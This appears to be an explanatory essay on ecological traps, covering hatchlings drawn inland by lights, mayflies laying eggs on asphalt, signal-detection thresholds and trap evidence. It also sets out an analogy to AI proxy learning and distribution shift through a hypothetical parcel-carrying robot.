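# Well-specified AI behavior that turns harmful when its environment changes: lessons from ecological traps

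## What an ecological trap is, and the terms needed to apply it to AI

An ecological trap is a habitat that an animal likes at least as much as other available habitat, even though the animal does worse there. Traps usually form when the surroundings change suddenly, often because of people, and the habitat becomes worse for the animal but keeps the features that attract it. Ecologists have written about these traps since the 1970s, mostly in birds. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers build systems that choose well in one setting and then use them in another.

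Sea turtle hatchlings show how this failure happens. They dig themselves out of the sand, mostly at night, and find the sea by an innate rule. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes how they crawl toward the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach lies over the water. They also head for violet and blue-green light, avoid yellow and orange, and turn away from tall dark outlines such as dunes, according to *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*. On a dark coast, all these cues lead to the sea. Where there are street lamps and hotels behind the beach, the brightest stretch of horizon can lie inland, and the hatchlings crawl that way, onto roads and into car parks. Some die of exhaustion or dehydration, and predators take others. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine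 ecosystems* reports that artificial light threatens all seven species of marine turtle, though its long-term toll is hard to measure in animals that can take decades to mature.

The hatchling has the same eyes and the same preference as its ancestors, and it crawls just as well. Hatchlings stop heading inland when managers shade the beachfront lamps or change their colour, so the fault lies in the lighting rather than the animals.

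The hatchling cannot follow a rule such as "go to the sea" because it cannot see the sea from the nest, let alone its own chances of survival there. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, trace ecological traps to the fact that an animal often has to choose before it can see the consequences. It therefore relies on a cue, an observable feature that stands in for the outcome. For example, a bird that feeds its young on insects may settle in spring where the leaves look fresh and green, because green leaves in spring have meant insects later on. The cue need not cause the good outcome, but it must accompany it often enough. Crawling toward the light works only as long as the brightest direction is probably the direction of the sea.

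Evolved decision rules are also no more complex than normal circumstances require, according to Noonan's university lectures *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 1* and its sequel, because a rule that tried to cover every contingency would risk responding to noise. Before there were hotels near beaches, a hatchling that stopped to check whether the glow came from one would have gained nothing and spent longer within reach of crabs. When the link between cue and outcome breaks, which is called decoupling, the animal's preference stays the same, but acting on it now leads to a bad result instead of a good one.

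### Ducks, gulls and two definitions

The term "ecological trap" comes from Miquelon Lake in Alberta, where ducks nested on small islands among dense colonies of gulls. *Ecological Aspects of Ducks Nesting in High Densities Among Larids* (Vermeer, 1968; larids are gulls and terns) reports that 26 of 29 gadwall clutches and 60 of 67 lesser scaup clutches hatched in 1964, but no ducklings from those nests survived to fly. The shores had no reeds to hide in, and California gulls swallowed the ducklings as soon as they entered the water.

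In *Ducks Nesting in Association with Gulls—An Ecological Trap?*, Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) followed ducks nesting near gulls on islands for three years. Nesting there seemed to benefit the ducks until their eggs hatched, because the gulls kept other egg-eating birds off the islands. The gulls took some duck eggs, but this was associated with the researchers' trapping and handling of the hens. Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that more than 90% of the eggs would have hatched without that disturbance. The losses came in the first week after hatching and rose with the number of gulls, with no ducklings surviving where the colony approached 500 pairs.

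Vermeer's observations on another island in the lake suggest that the ducks were drawn to other birds rather than to the ground itself. In 1964 common terns nested at one tip of that island, and two pairs of scaup and two of pintail nested beside them and nowhere else on the island. The next year a single pair of terns nested some 300 feet away, and four duck nests, again two of each species, appeared within fifteen feet of it. Nesting near terns may serve ducks well, because terns raise the alarm and do not eat ducklings, but the same habit was disastrous among California gulls, which do eat them. Four nests a year is weak evidence of a preference, however. Robertson and Hutto, who later set criteria for proving a trap, found no measure of preference in the 1972 paper, so the case that gave the phenomenon its name would not meet the modern criteria.

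It also has no obvious human cause, since nobody had built the gull colony. The emphasis on human disturbance came with Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002). *Ecological and evolutionary traps* starts from environments that people have altered suddenly, where a cue that used to be reliable may no longer lead to a good result. It defines ecological traps as the result of "poor habitat choices based on cues that correlated formerly with habitat quality". It places them in a wider class, evolutionary traps, in which the cues behind "any behavioral or life-history decision" no longer predict the decision's usual results. The mechanism is the same for every kind of decision. Adult sea turtles swallow clear plastic that looks like jellyfish, and males of one beetle species try to mate with beer bottles, whose surface resembles a female's wing cases; Noonan lists both as evolutionary traps. Strictly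 speaking, the hatchlings belong with these examples, because they are choosing a direction rather than a place to live.

The 2002 definition does not compare habitats, but later ones do. Battin (2004), in *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats*, defines a trap as a low-quality habitat that animals prefer over better habitat that is available. Robertson and Hutto also count cases in which animals like the two habitats equally, since an animal that cannot tell good from bad will sometimes end up in the bad one. They also doubt that the environmental change has to be recent. A small trap in a large area of good habitat puts little pressure on the population to evolve to avoid it, so the trap might last a long time, and Battin mentions studies that suggest traps exist even in fairly pristine places. A trap therefore does not require sudden human change, although that is the most likely cause.

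### What a trap is not

Animals often live in poor habitat because they can't get anything better. Among the studies that other scientists had cited as evidence of traps, Robertson and Hutto found one in which older geese kept young geese out of the native habitat, so the young fed on farmland with a poor food supply. The young geese may well have suffered, but they had not misjudged the farmland, and they would presumably have moved if the older birds had left. Counting animals therefore cannot show whether a habitat is a trap, because the animals crowded into a bad habitat may be those that lost the competition for a good one.

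A trap is also easy to confuse with a population sink, where deaths exceed births and only immigration maintains the population. Suppose a pair of birds must leave two surviving young to replace itself. A wood where pairs average one is a sink, but it is not a trap if birds go there only when better woods are full. Now suppose pairs average two and a half surviving young in a hayfield and four in the meadow next door, yet the birds prefer the hayfield. The hayfield is a trap even though its population is growing. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* describes a similar case in northwest Europe, where red-backed shrikes prefer open ground created by farming but breed less well there than in nearby forest. Robertson and Hutto therefore insist that a trap concerns the behaviour of individuals, not populations.

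Birds leave an unattractive sink as soon as their numbers fall and the good woods have room, but they stay in a trap because they prefer it. Even as the population shrinks, its members keep settling in the worst place. Battin warns that the usual population models can therefore overestimate a population's prospects, because they assume sources and sinks but leave out habitat choice.

Animals can also do badly because something is wrong with them or because something harms them directly. Cape vultures like high perches and are often electrocuted on pylons. People also shoot and poison them. Noonan uses these two kinds of death to separate traps from direct disturbance. A bullet can kill a vulture whatever its preferences, whereas a pylon kills it because it prefers high perches, a preference that served vultures well on cliffs and trees. The distinction is not always this clear. In Robertson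 and Hutto's summary of the vulture research, the victims are young birds, presumably because they are clumsier fliers. To the extent that clumsiness kills them, they die from a lack of skill, and the trap explains only why they were on the pylon.

### The AI vocabulary

Engineers build most modern AI systems by training them rather than by writing out their rules. They choose an objective, which is a numerical score for how well the system does, and training adjusts the system's internal settings over many examples or trials to raise that score. Training produces a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. A policy can be fixed or learned, and an agent is anything that observes and acts, including a thermostat or a hatchling. Deployment is the use of the system on real tasks after training.

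In a hypothetical example, a company trains a robot to carry parcels to a packing bench. The objective is correct, giving one point for each parcel on the bench and nothing for a parcel anywhere else. In every hall used for training, the bench happens to stand under the brightest lamp. Carrying parcels to the bench and carrying them to the brightest lamp therefore earn the same score, so training may produce either rule, and the scores from those halls would not reveal which one the robot learned. If it learned the rule about the lamp, it learned a proxy, a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in some settings and not in others.

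The company then installs the robot in a warehouse where the brightest lamp hangs over the fire exit. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it now operates in. The robot steers around the staff and drops nothing, but it stacks the parcels in front of the exit.

The objective would have given those parcels no points, but it was used only during training. Once the robot has finished learning, it acts on its policy alone, just as the hatchling is drawn to bright horizons without any sense of its own reproductive prospects. Behaviour can therefore go wrong even when designers have correctly specified what they want. If they had awarded points for parcels under the lamp, this would be the more familiar case in which the system does what its designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing.

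### How the two fields correspond

The terms line up as follows.

| In the animal case | In the AI case |
|---|---|
| Cue | The feature of an observation on which the system acts |
| Evolved preference | Learned policy |
| Natural selection in past environments | Training |
| The environment after the change | Deployment after a distribution shift |
| Fitness (survival and reproduction) | What the designers or the affected people want |

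The upper rows apply to AI fairly well. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that animals often meet a new situation with the responses that worked before, attacking what smells like food and fleeing what looks like danger. A system with a fixed policy can only respond this way. The exclusions also apply. If every action open to the robot would have blocked some exit, it was not in a trap, because it had no better option. A failed camera would not be a trap either, since the robot would be broken and need a new camera.

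The bottom row is a looser match. In biology, selection shaped the animal's preference according to fitness, and ecologists also use fitness to judge that the animal now does badly. In AI, the two standards differ. The training objective shapes the policy, but the judgement that the outcome is bad depends on what people want. No one can count that the way ecologists count fledglings, and the designers, customers and neighbours may disagree about it. Anyone who says that an AI system is in something like a trap therefore has to say by whose standards the outcome is worse.

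The analogy is imperfect because a trapped animal harms itself, while a robot can harm others and lose nothing. The hatchling dies in the car park, and the duck among the gulls loses her own brood. The robot that blocks the exit endangers the people inside the building, who may have had no part in choosing or training it. An animal with a bad rule also leaves fewer descendants to inherit the rule, even if nobody notices. Nothing similar removes a bad policy from a machine. The policy can stay in use, and its owner can copy it to a thousand other warehouses, until someone notices the damage, traces it to the policy, and has the power and a reason to change it.

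## How a cue comes apart from what it used to predict

A habitat becomes a trap when it looks better to an animal than it is. Robertson and Hutto describe three ways this can happen: the habitat can become more attractive while its quality stays the same, fall in quality while it looks the same, or become more attractive and worse at once. They illustrate these with four imagined scenarios, labelled A to D.

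In scenarios A and B, an animal judges habitat by shrub density. Habitat X has few shrubs and is poor, while habitat Y has many and is good. In scenario A, a restoration programme plants shrubs in X until they are as dense as in Y. X is still poorer, but the animal cannot tell the two apart and is equally likely to settle in either. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. In scenario B, the programme keeps planting until X has more shrubs than any normal habitat. The animal now prefers X to Y, which makes X a severe trap.

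In scenarios C and D, the insect-eating bird again settles where the leaves are green, but forest managers spray part of its wood to kill the insects. In scenario C, the spray leaves no visible trace, so the birds settle as readily in the sprayed part as in the rest. This is an equal-preference trap. In scenario D, the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look even fresher than usual. The birds therefore prefer the sprayed part, which makes the trap severe.

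Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to harm a population more, because they draw animals out of good habitat. Suppose the managers spray half of a large wood. In scenario C, about half the birds end up in the sprayed part. In scenario D, nearly all of them may go there, even though they would have raised more young in the unsprayed half.

A trap's severity depends on how the habitat ranks against the alternatives after the change. Scenario C produces an equal-preference trap only because the two parts of the wood already looked alike. If the managers had sprayed all of the birds' favourite wood until it was worse than their second choice nearby, the birds would still have preferred it, and the trap would have been severe even though the cue hadn't changed.

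The kind of change may also affect whether a population survives. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) uses a mathematical model in which traps that form when existing habitat deteriorates are more likely to lead to extinction than traps that people add to the landscape. One likely reason is that spraying a good wood removes good habitat as well as creating a trap, whereas planting shrubs on poor ground leaves the good habitat intact.

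### Supernormal stimuli

The extra shrubs in scenario B are a supernormal stimulus, a cue that provokes a stronger response than anything the animal would meet in nature. The term comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who found that a territorial male stickleback ignores a model fish without a red belly but attacks crude objects that hardly look like fish, as long as they are red underneath. The male responds to one feature of a rival rather than to the whole fish, so an experimenter can exaggerate that feature. The Scientist describes a similar experiment on chickadees, small songbirds in which the largest and healthiest males have the highest crests. When researchers put pointed caps on runts, females chose the runts over fitter males without caps.

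A preference can overshoot like this for the same reason the parcel robot could learn the lamp rule. "The more shrubs, the better" and "the more shrubs, the better, up to a point" lead to the same choice in every habitat the animal's ancestors saw, so their history doesn't determine what the animal will do in a habitat with twice as many shrubs.

Some modern materials are supernormal by accident. Dragonflies and damselflies find water by looking for horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly in the horizontal plane, as they do after reflecting off a pond. Crude oil reflects light in the same way. When pipelines destroyed during the Gulf War left lakes of oil, dragonflies flew to the oil even where there was suitable water nearby, stuck to it and died. Robertson and Hutto class these slicks with scenario B, as they do the asphalt roads on which mayflies lay their eggs. Street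 lighting can make such a road even more attractive, though the road is unsuitable for eggs whether or not it is lit. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, point out that insects navigate by the moon and that asphalt polarizes the lamplight it reflects, so a lit road looks like a pond at night.

A false cue can mislead an animal without being stronger than the real one. Greggor, Clayton and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, explain that animals tend to treat a new object like the familiar things it resembles. This helps when a new predator looks like an old one, but it causes mistakes when the resemblance is misleading, which happens more easily the fewer features an animal checks. Seabirds, for example, use the smell of dimethyl sulfide to find food, and plastic drifting in the ocean gives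 off the same smell. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* attributes the birds' mistaking plastic for food to their reliance on so narrow a set of cues.

### When following a cue stops paying

A cue can still be right most of the time and yet do harm to an agent that follows it. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of acting on ambiguous evidence, shows when this happens. Suppose an agent can either respond to a cue, for example by settling where the leaves are green, or not respond and go elsewhere. If the cue is right, responding leaves the agent better off by an amount B than not responding. If the cue is wrong, responding leaves it worse off by an amount C. If p is the probability that the cue is right, the average gain from responding is

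pB − (1 − p)C.

Responding pays only if this is more than zero, so pB must exceed C − pC. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, or

p > C / (B + C).

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. In the version that *The threshold model revisited* attributes to Pauker and Kassirer, B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and C is the harm of treating someone who does not.

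Let B be 10 and C be 40, in whatever unit measures the agent's success. The threshold is then 40/50, or 0.8. If the cue is right 95% of the time, each response gains 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 on average. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, each response loses 10 on average, because the expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 16.

A change in either the outcome or the cue can lower p, the share of green woods that have insects, from 0.95 to 0.6. Suppose 95 out of 100 green woods are full of insects. Foresters could spray 35 of those 95 with insecticide, leaving 60 green woods out of 100 with insects. Engineers would call this a concept shift, a change in the outcome that goes with a given input. The foresters could instead make 58 barren woods look just as green, so that 95 green woods out of 158 had insects, which is also about 60%. A bird that chooses woods by how green they are would do equally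 badly in both cases.

How far p can fall before responding does harm depends on the loss from a wrong response. The table gives the average result of each response for two values of C, with B fixed at 10.

| Probability that the cue is right | Average result if an error costs 40 | Average result if an error costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +7.5 | +9.4 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +7.5 |
| 0.60 | −10 | +5 |
| 0.20 | −30 | 0 |

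When errors do little harm, the cue can lose most of its accuracy and still be worth following. But if each error means a loss of 40, following the cue goes from a gain to a small loss when its accuracy falls to 0.79. Someone who checked only the accuracy might see no reason for concern, because the cue would still be right almost four times in five.

Errors can also become more harmful while the cue stays just as accurate. With p at 0.95 and B at 10, responding does more harm than good on average once the harm from an error exceeds 190. The old rule then fails even though the cue still predicts the outcome, so this is not decoupling. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) warn of both problems, saying that the probability of errors and the harm they do are likely to differ greatly between an animal's evolutionary past and its present.

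Once responding to a cue loses on average, an agent that follows the cue more reliably loses more. Over 100 encounters at p = 0.95, an agent that responds every time gains 750, while one that is distracted half the time and does nothing gains 375. At p = 0.6, the first agent loses 1,000 and the second loses 500. Similarly, a robot that mistakenly delivers parcels to the fire exit will block it sooner if it never drops one. Being better at detecting the outcome itself, such as by counting insects before settling, would still help.

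Prey that evolved where safe and dangerous situations were easy to tell apart can be more vulnerable to new predators, according to the models in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019). They seldom made mistakes before the new predators arrived, partly because their old surroundings made the choice easy.

### Perceptual traps

An animal can also make the opposite mistake and avoid a good option because its cues look bad. Michael Patten and Jeffrey Kelly named this a perceptual trap in 2010. In the formula, the animal fails to respond even though p is above the threshold. If an error loses only 2.5 and the cue is right 60% of the time, an agent that stays away misses an average gain of 5 at every encounter.

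Patten and Kelly's main example was the lesser prairie-chicken, a ground-nesting grouse. To grow more grass for cattle, ranchers spray its oak grassland with a herbicide that thins the shrubs. Females avoid the treated land, but those that nest there succeed about as often as females elsewhere, perhaps because the taller grass hides their nests. This shows that the birds misjudge treated land, but not that they would do better by moving there. The spotted towhee and the rufous-crowned sparrow are stronger examples. They tend to avoid small, isolated fragments of habitat, although their nests do better there because fewer snakes raid them.

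Natural selection may be slower to correct a tendency to avoid good habitat than a preference for bad habitat. Animals in an ecological trap leave fewer young than those outside it, so selection against their preference should be strong. But the few animals that venture into an undervalued habitat may not leave more young than the rest, because small groups can struggle to establish themselves even where conditions are good.

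An animal can miss out on a good new food by ignoring it as well as by avoiding it. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, therefore extend signal detection theory from two choices to three: approach, avoid and ignore. Fear of anything unfamiliar can also keep an animal from eating the food. Greggor and colleagues compare an animal that refuses new food with one whose mouthparts cannot handle it, since neither eats it.

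### Why some animals flee too much and others too little

The harm done by past errors helps explain which mistake an animal is likely to make. Engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because a missed fire can kill and a false alarm is only a nuisance. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and always works, and a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, there is no lion 99 times out of 100.

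The animal does not calculate this chance. It hears a noise of a certain loudness and runs if the noise is loud enough, and selection has set the level at which it runs. Signal detection theory gives the best level, x, as the one at which

P(x | danger) / P(x | no danger) = [(1 − q) / q] × [C / B].

The left side is how often a noise of that loudness occurs when there is a lion, divided by how often it occurs when there is not. On the right, q is how common lions are, C is the cost of running for nothing, and B is the benefit of running from a real lion. This is the earlier rule, written in terms of the loudness of the noise instead of the probability that the noise means danger. If lions are present 10% of the time and C/B is 1/99, as in Nesse's example, the right side is 1/11. The animal should run even from a noise that is eleven times as common when there is no lion.

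Every term on the right side describes the conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived. If lions disappear or running takes more energy, the best level changes, but the animal keeps the old one until it learns or its descendants evolve. Animals with a dangerous past are therefore prone to avoid things that are now safe. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* predicts that a species surrounded by poisonous prey is unlikely to try a harmless new kind. Animals with a safe past tend to make the opposite mistake, and those that evolved on islands without predators often ignore signs that a predator is near.

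In *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017) modelled how needless fear can harm prey. In each period, their imaginary prey either forages, which adds one unit to its energy reserves, or hides, which uses one up. When its reserves reach ten units, it uses six to produce one young. Predators are present 10% of the time, and the signs of them are ambiguous. Trimmer and colleagues first worked out how strong a sign of danger should be before the prey hides, at each level of reserves. Well-fed prey should hide more readily, because it has more to lose and can more safely miss a meal. They then added harmless newcomers that look dangerous, such as tourists, while the prey kept its old thresholds.

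The newcomers killed no prey, and no prey starved, but more prey died because those that kept hiding from newcomers ran low on energy and then had to forage while real predators were about. Where newcomers were common and the prey could not tell them from predators, the expected number of young fell by about 75%. Resetting the thresholds to suit the new conditions still left a loss of more than 60%. Most of the loss therefore came from the newcomers' resemblance to predators, which left the prey with less information than before, rather than from the old threshold.

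Trimmer and colleagues also found that the newcomers did more damage if running away had worked well in the past. A reliable escape makes B large and lowers the threshold, so the prey runs from more harmless things. Even removing half the real predators did not always make up for this. With a moderate number of newcomers, the prey lived longer than before but had fewer young, because it seldom saved enough energy to breed. Field studies they cite are broadly consistent with the model. Among hoatzins, a South American bird, fewer chicks survived to fledge in areas with many tourists, and juveniles weighed less.

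The simple threshold formula is limited because it treats each choice as the only one. It predicts that an animal should flee more readily when predators are more common. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found that the opposite can be true when an animal has to choose repeatedly. Hiding uses energy, and if predators are always common, the animal will have to replace that energy later at the same risk. It should therefore be bolder than an animal in a safer place, which can hide from every rustle and eat afterwards. If the danger is likely to pass soon, waiting is the better choice and the usual prediction holds.

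How strongly an animal reacts to signs of danger depends on how long past dangers lasted, as well as how severe they were. Some experimental evidence supports this. Cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish from safer conditions, though results across species are mixed. An animal with a dangerous past may therefore be easily frightened if the danger was intermittent, but bold if it was constant.

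## How a trap is demonstrated, and how much evidence there is

To show that animals are in a trap, a biologist has to measure both what they choose and how they fare afterwards. Robertson and Hutto set three criteria:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like the two equally.
2. Some reasonable measure of fitness, such as survival or the number of young raised, differs between the habitats.
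3. The animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one of two habitats that they like equally.

The first criterion is the hardest to meet. Preference here means how likely an animal is to choose an option when others are available. Many biologists have instead counted animals or nests per hectare, but a crowded area may be full of animals that lost the competition for better habitat, as Weldon notes in *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection*, a master's thesis on songbirds. A reef may also have more fish than its neighbour only because fewer died there after settling, as Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2021) point out in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*.

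Robertson and Hutto suggest five better measures of habitat preference. The first is the order in which animals settle. Migratory birds that arrive first each spring have the most breeding sites to choose from, so the habitat that fills first is probably the one they prefer. Second, dominant individuals should hold more than their share of the preferred habitat. Third, birds with a territory there should return to it each year, and birds elsewhere should move in when a territory becomes vacant. Fourth, numbers there should stay fairly steady, because the less popular habitat fills up only in years when there are too many birds for the preferred one. Fifth, a researcher can run a choice experiment that presents the options side by side.

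The first four measures can mislead if used alone. For example, birds of different ages may arrive at different times regardless of which habitat they prefer. Robertson and Hutto therefore recommend combining several measures and running experiments where possible. A laboratory may lack some of the cues and competitors found in the wild, though.

### The 2006 audit

Robertson and Hutto applied their criteria to 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that other scientists had cited as evidence of one. Only eight measured preference adequately. Another 18 relied on density, and six inferred preference from animals using a habitat more than its area would predict, which has the same weakness. Five measured how often predators raided artificial nests. These experiments could not reveal a preference because no bird had chosen the nest sites.

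Five papers met all three criteria, and three of those replicated their results on more than one plot of each habitat. The duck study from Miquelon Lake was not among the five. Many of the others were written for different purposes, so failing the audit does not mean they were bad research.

Both unreplicated studies were of birds. Blackcaps settled in a plantation of exotic black locust trees before natural floodplain forest, but predators destroyed more of their nests in the plantation. Chestnut-collared longspurs, which live on the prairie, arrived equally early in native vegetation and in stands of an introduced plant. Those in the introduced plant bred less successfully and their nestlings grew more slowly, which suggests an equal-preference trap. But with only one plot of each habitat, some other peculiarity of the plots could explain the difference.

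A clear preference is not enough to demonstrate a trap either. Female goldeneyes, a kind of diving duck, preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable harm from choosing them, although other scientists had cited the preference as evidence of a trap.

Even a study that meets all three criteria may measure only part of an animal's life. Of the 45 papers, 27 measured only reproduction, six measured only survival, and one measured both. Robertson and Hutto warn that a choice may lower breeding success in one season but still benefit the animal over its lifetime, since the best nest sites can change from year to year.

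### Mayflies on asphalt

One of the three replicated studies explains why mayflies lay their eggs on roads. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) studied mayflies that swarmed and mated every year above an asphalt road within a few metres of a mountain creek near Budapest. Entomologists had suggested that mayflies use roads as landmarks for swarming, or that they mistake shiny wet roads for water. The first idea doesn't explain the egg-laying, since females do not normally lay on landmarks, and the second doesn't explain why they lay on dry roads.

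Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road, half a metre apart, and changed their order at random. They counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. At the busiest moment of one evening, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on white plastic or aluminium foil. The table combines their counts for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, over three evenings. The degree of polarization is the share of reflected light that vibrates in a single plane.

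| Surface | Degree of polarization | Landings for every 100 on the black plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 100 |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Not counted |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 2 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 1 |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 1 |

The mayflies ignored the black plastic when the researchers held it upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer polarized horizontally. Darkness alone does not explain why the plastic attracted them, because the matt black cloth was about as dark. Smell is an unlikely explanation, since the black and white plastic were the same material, and the sheets did not differ in temperature.

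These counts compare one sheet with another, not the road with the creek. Robertson and Hutto class asphalt as a severe trap, meaning that mayflies prefer it to water. Some indirect evidence supports this. The dry road polarized light strongly and evenly, whereas ripples made the creek's reflection patchy, and the road's warmth let the mayflies swarm for about 15 minutes longer. But the evidence for an equal preference is stronger, because all six species that Kriska and colleagues watched behaved over the road as they did over water. An equal preference is enough for a trap, and the harm is beyond doubt, because a female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs and any she lays on asphalt die.

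Later research on one of those six species, *Ephemera danica*, shows how some mayflies reach the road. Females swarm above the creek, then fly upstream. Those that come to a bridge may turn off and follow the asphalt instead, according to *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017).

### Buntings at the forest edge

The indigo bunting is a North American songbird that nests where forest meets open ground. These edges once formed around small natural clearings and land kept open by fire. Edges that people create look much the same to a bunting but tend to attract more predators.

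*The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings* (Weldon and Haddad, 2005) tested whether these edges are traps, using eight experimental landscapes in South Carolina where managers had cleared patches of forest. The patches were equal in area, but some were compact rectangles and others had a more irregular outline with 50% more edge. This let the researchers separate the effect of edge from the effect of patch size.

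The buntings preferred the patches with more edge, where pairs raised significantly fewer young. Robertson and Hutto accepted the evidence of preference because these patches attracted older males, which were more likely to return the next year. Weldon reports that the difference in breeding success arose early in the season. Predators later took more nests in the rectangular patches too, but not enough to eliminate the difference.

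Other birds in the same clearings showed no clear sign of a trap, though the other migratory species tended in the same direction. A habitat can therefore be a trap for one species but not for others living there. The experiment is less precise than the mayfly study about what the animals were responding to, because an edge differs from the middle of a clearing in many ways.

### Are traps rare, or hard to detect?

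In 2006, Robertson and Hutto found little good evidence of traps and concluded that they were rare, hard to detect, or both. Biologists have since found many more. For *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (2019), Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 that demonstrated a trap, affecting 100 species in all.

The two reviews counted different things, so the increase from five papers to 43 does not directly measure progress. The later review included evolutionary traps of every kind, such as those involving food and mates, but left out species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had not assessed. Still, 43 papers are too many to dismiss traps as a curiosity.

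Just over half of the 100 species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds and 20% of all mammals. Traps may have helped endanger them, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that biologists may simply study rare species more closely.

The best evidence that traps are hard to detect comes from Swearer and colleagues' review of 518 studies of how marine animals respond to changes made by people. Only 18 of the studies combined an experimental test of preference with a direct measure of survival or reproduction. Of those 18, five found no clear difference in fitness between habitats, six found evidence consistent with a trap, and seven found that the animals were choosing well.

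Finding six traps in 13 complete tests doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common traps are, since researchers may test the places where they already suspect a problem. But if traps were very rare, finding six in so few tests would be surprising. The other 500 studies do little to show whether traps are common or rare, because they did not collect the strongest evidence on both preference and fitness. The same is true of the 37 papers in the 2006 audit that had no adequate measure of preference.

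Traps are also hard to notice because people often don't know which cues an animal uses and may be unable to perceive them. Human eyes barely register polarized light, so an entomologist can't see what makes a dry road look like a pond to some insects. Robertson and Blumstein explain that a trap can also draw animals in from better habitat nearby, which hides the deaths in the trap itself. A survey might then find plenty of animals in the trap and a decline somewhere else.

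People seem to have little trouble making traps deliberately. Octopuses like to shelter in holes, and fishers have caught them by lowering pots into the sea since at least the third century. Swearer and colleagues count these pots as ecological traps because the octopuses choose them and die as a result.

Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, found that most studies covered a small number of habitat patches close together, and that most concerned land animals, especially birds in Europe and North America. Newer work suggests that some traps may depend on the presence of other animals. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) describes a potential trap in which young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their own species are there. If the adults are there only because they have not yet left or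 died, their numbers could mislead both the young fish and biologists who use them to judge the quality of the habitat.

How common traps are also depends on the definition. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* simulated linked habitats and found that more than 87% of the landscapes contained naturally poor patches that still attracted animals, for example because they were large. The paper did not count these patches as traps, because nothing had changed their quality or their appeal. Robertson and Hutto's three criteria do not require a change, so these patches could qualify under them. The simulation cannot show how often such patches occur in nature, but a biologist who counted them as traps would probably find many more traps.

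The difficulty of detecting traps seems to explain much of the early lack of evidence for them. This doesn't show that traps are common, and nobody has yet tested a representative sample of species and habitats.

### What traps do to populations

A field study can show that animals do worse in the habitat they prefer without showing that their population will die out. Robertson and Blumstein note that almost all the evidence that traps threaten whole populations comes from simulations.

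*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* simulated migratory birds in a landscape with room for 1,000 of them. At first the population could grow by 7% a year in the best habitat and by 2% in the second-best, and the birds preferred the best. After 20 years, the researchers either degraded the best habitat until deaths exceeded births there, or turned unused land into habitat that was equally poor but looked as good as the best. They then ran the simulation for another 100 years.

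The model measures the strength of a trap by the covariance between where birds settle and how many descendants they leave. If a share p of the birds settles in the preferred habitat, this is

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀),

where w₁ is the average number of descendants of birds in the preferred habitat and w₀ is the average for birds elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the birds settle in a trap and leave 0.9 descendants each, while the rest leave 1.02. The covariance is then 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.12), or about −0.02. A negative value means that the birds that followed their preference did worse. If every bird settled in the trap, p would be 1 and the covariance would be zero, because there would be no birds elsewhere to compare them with.

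Degradation caused more extinctions, but it also left the landscape worse overall than the added trap did. The researchers therefore ran the model again with the two landscapes equally good on average. Degradation still caused more extinctions, though the difference was smaller. Many populations survived a trap, particularly an added one, but they shrank, which made them more likely to die out by chance.

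Animals often live in many separate patches of habitat and move between them. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* modelled networks of up to 50 patches and compared each network with and without traps. Across 2,688 simulations, traps reduced the growth rate of the network's total population by a median of about 45%. They did the most damage when they were very attractive, greatly reduced survival or breeding, and made up a large share of the habitat.

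Species that travelled further suffered more from traps. Moving between patches usually helps a species to recolonize places where it has died out, but it also brings more animals into contact with traps and takes young away from good habitat. In a few simulations, the population benefited from traps that did little harm and lay in the middle of the network, where they served as stepping stones between better patches.

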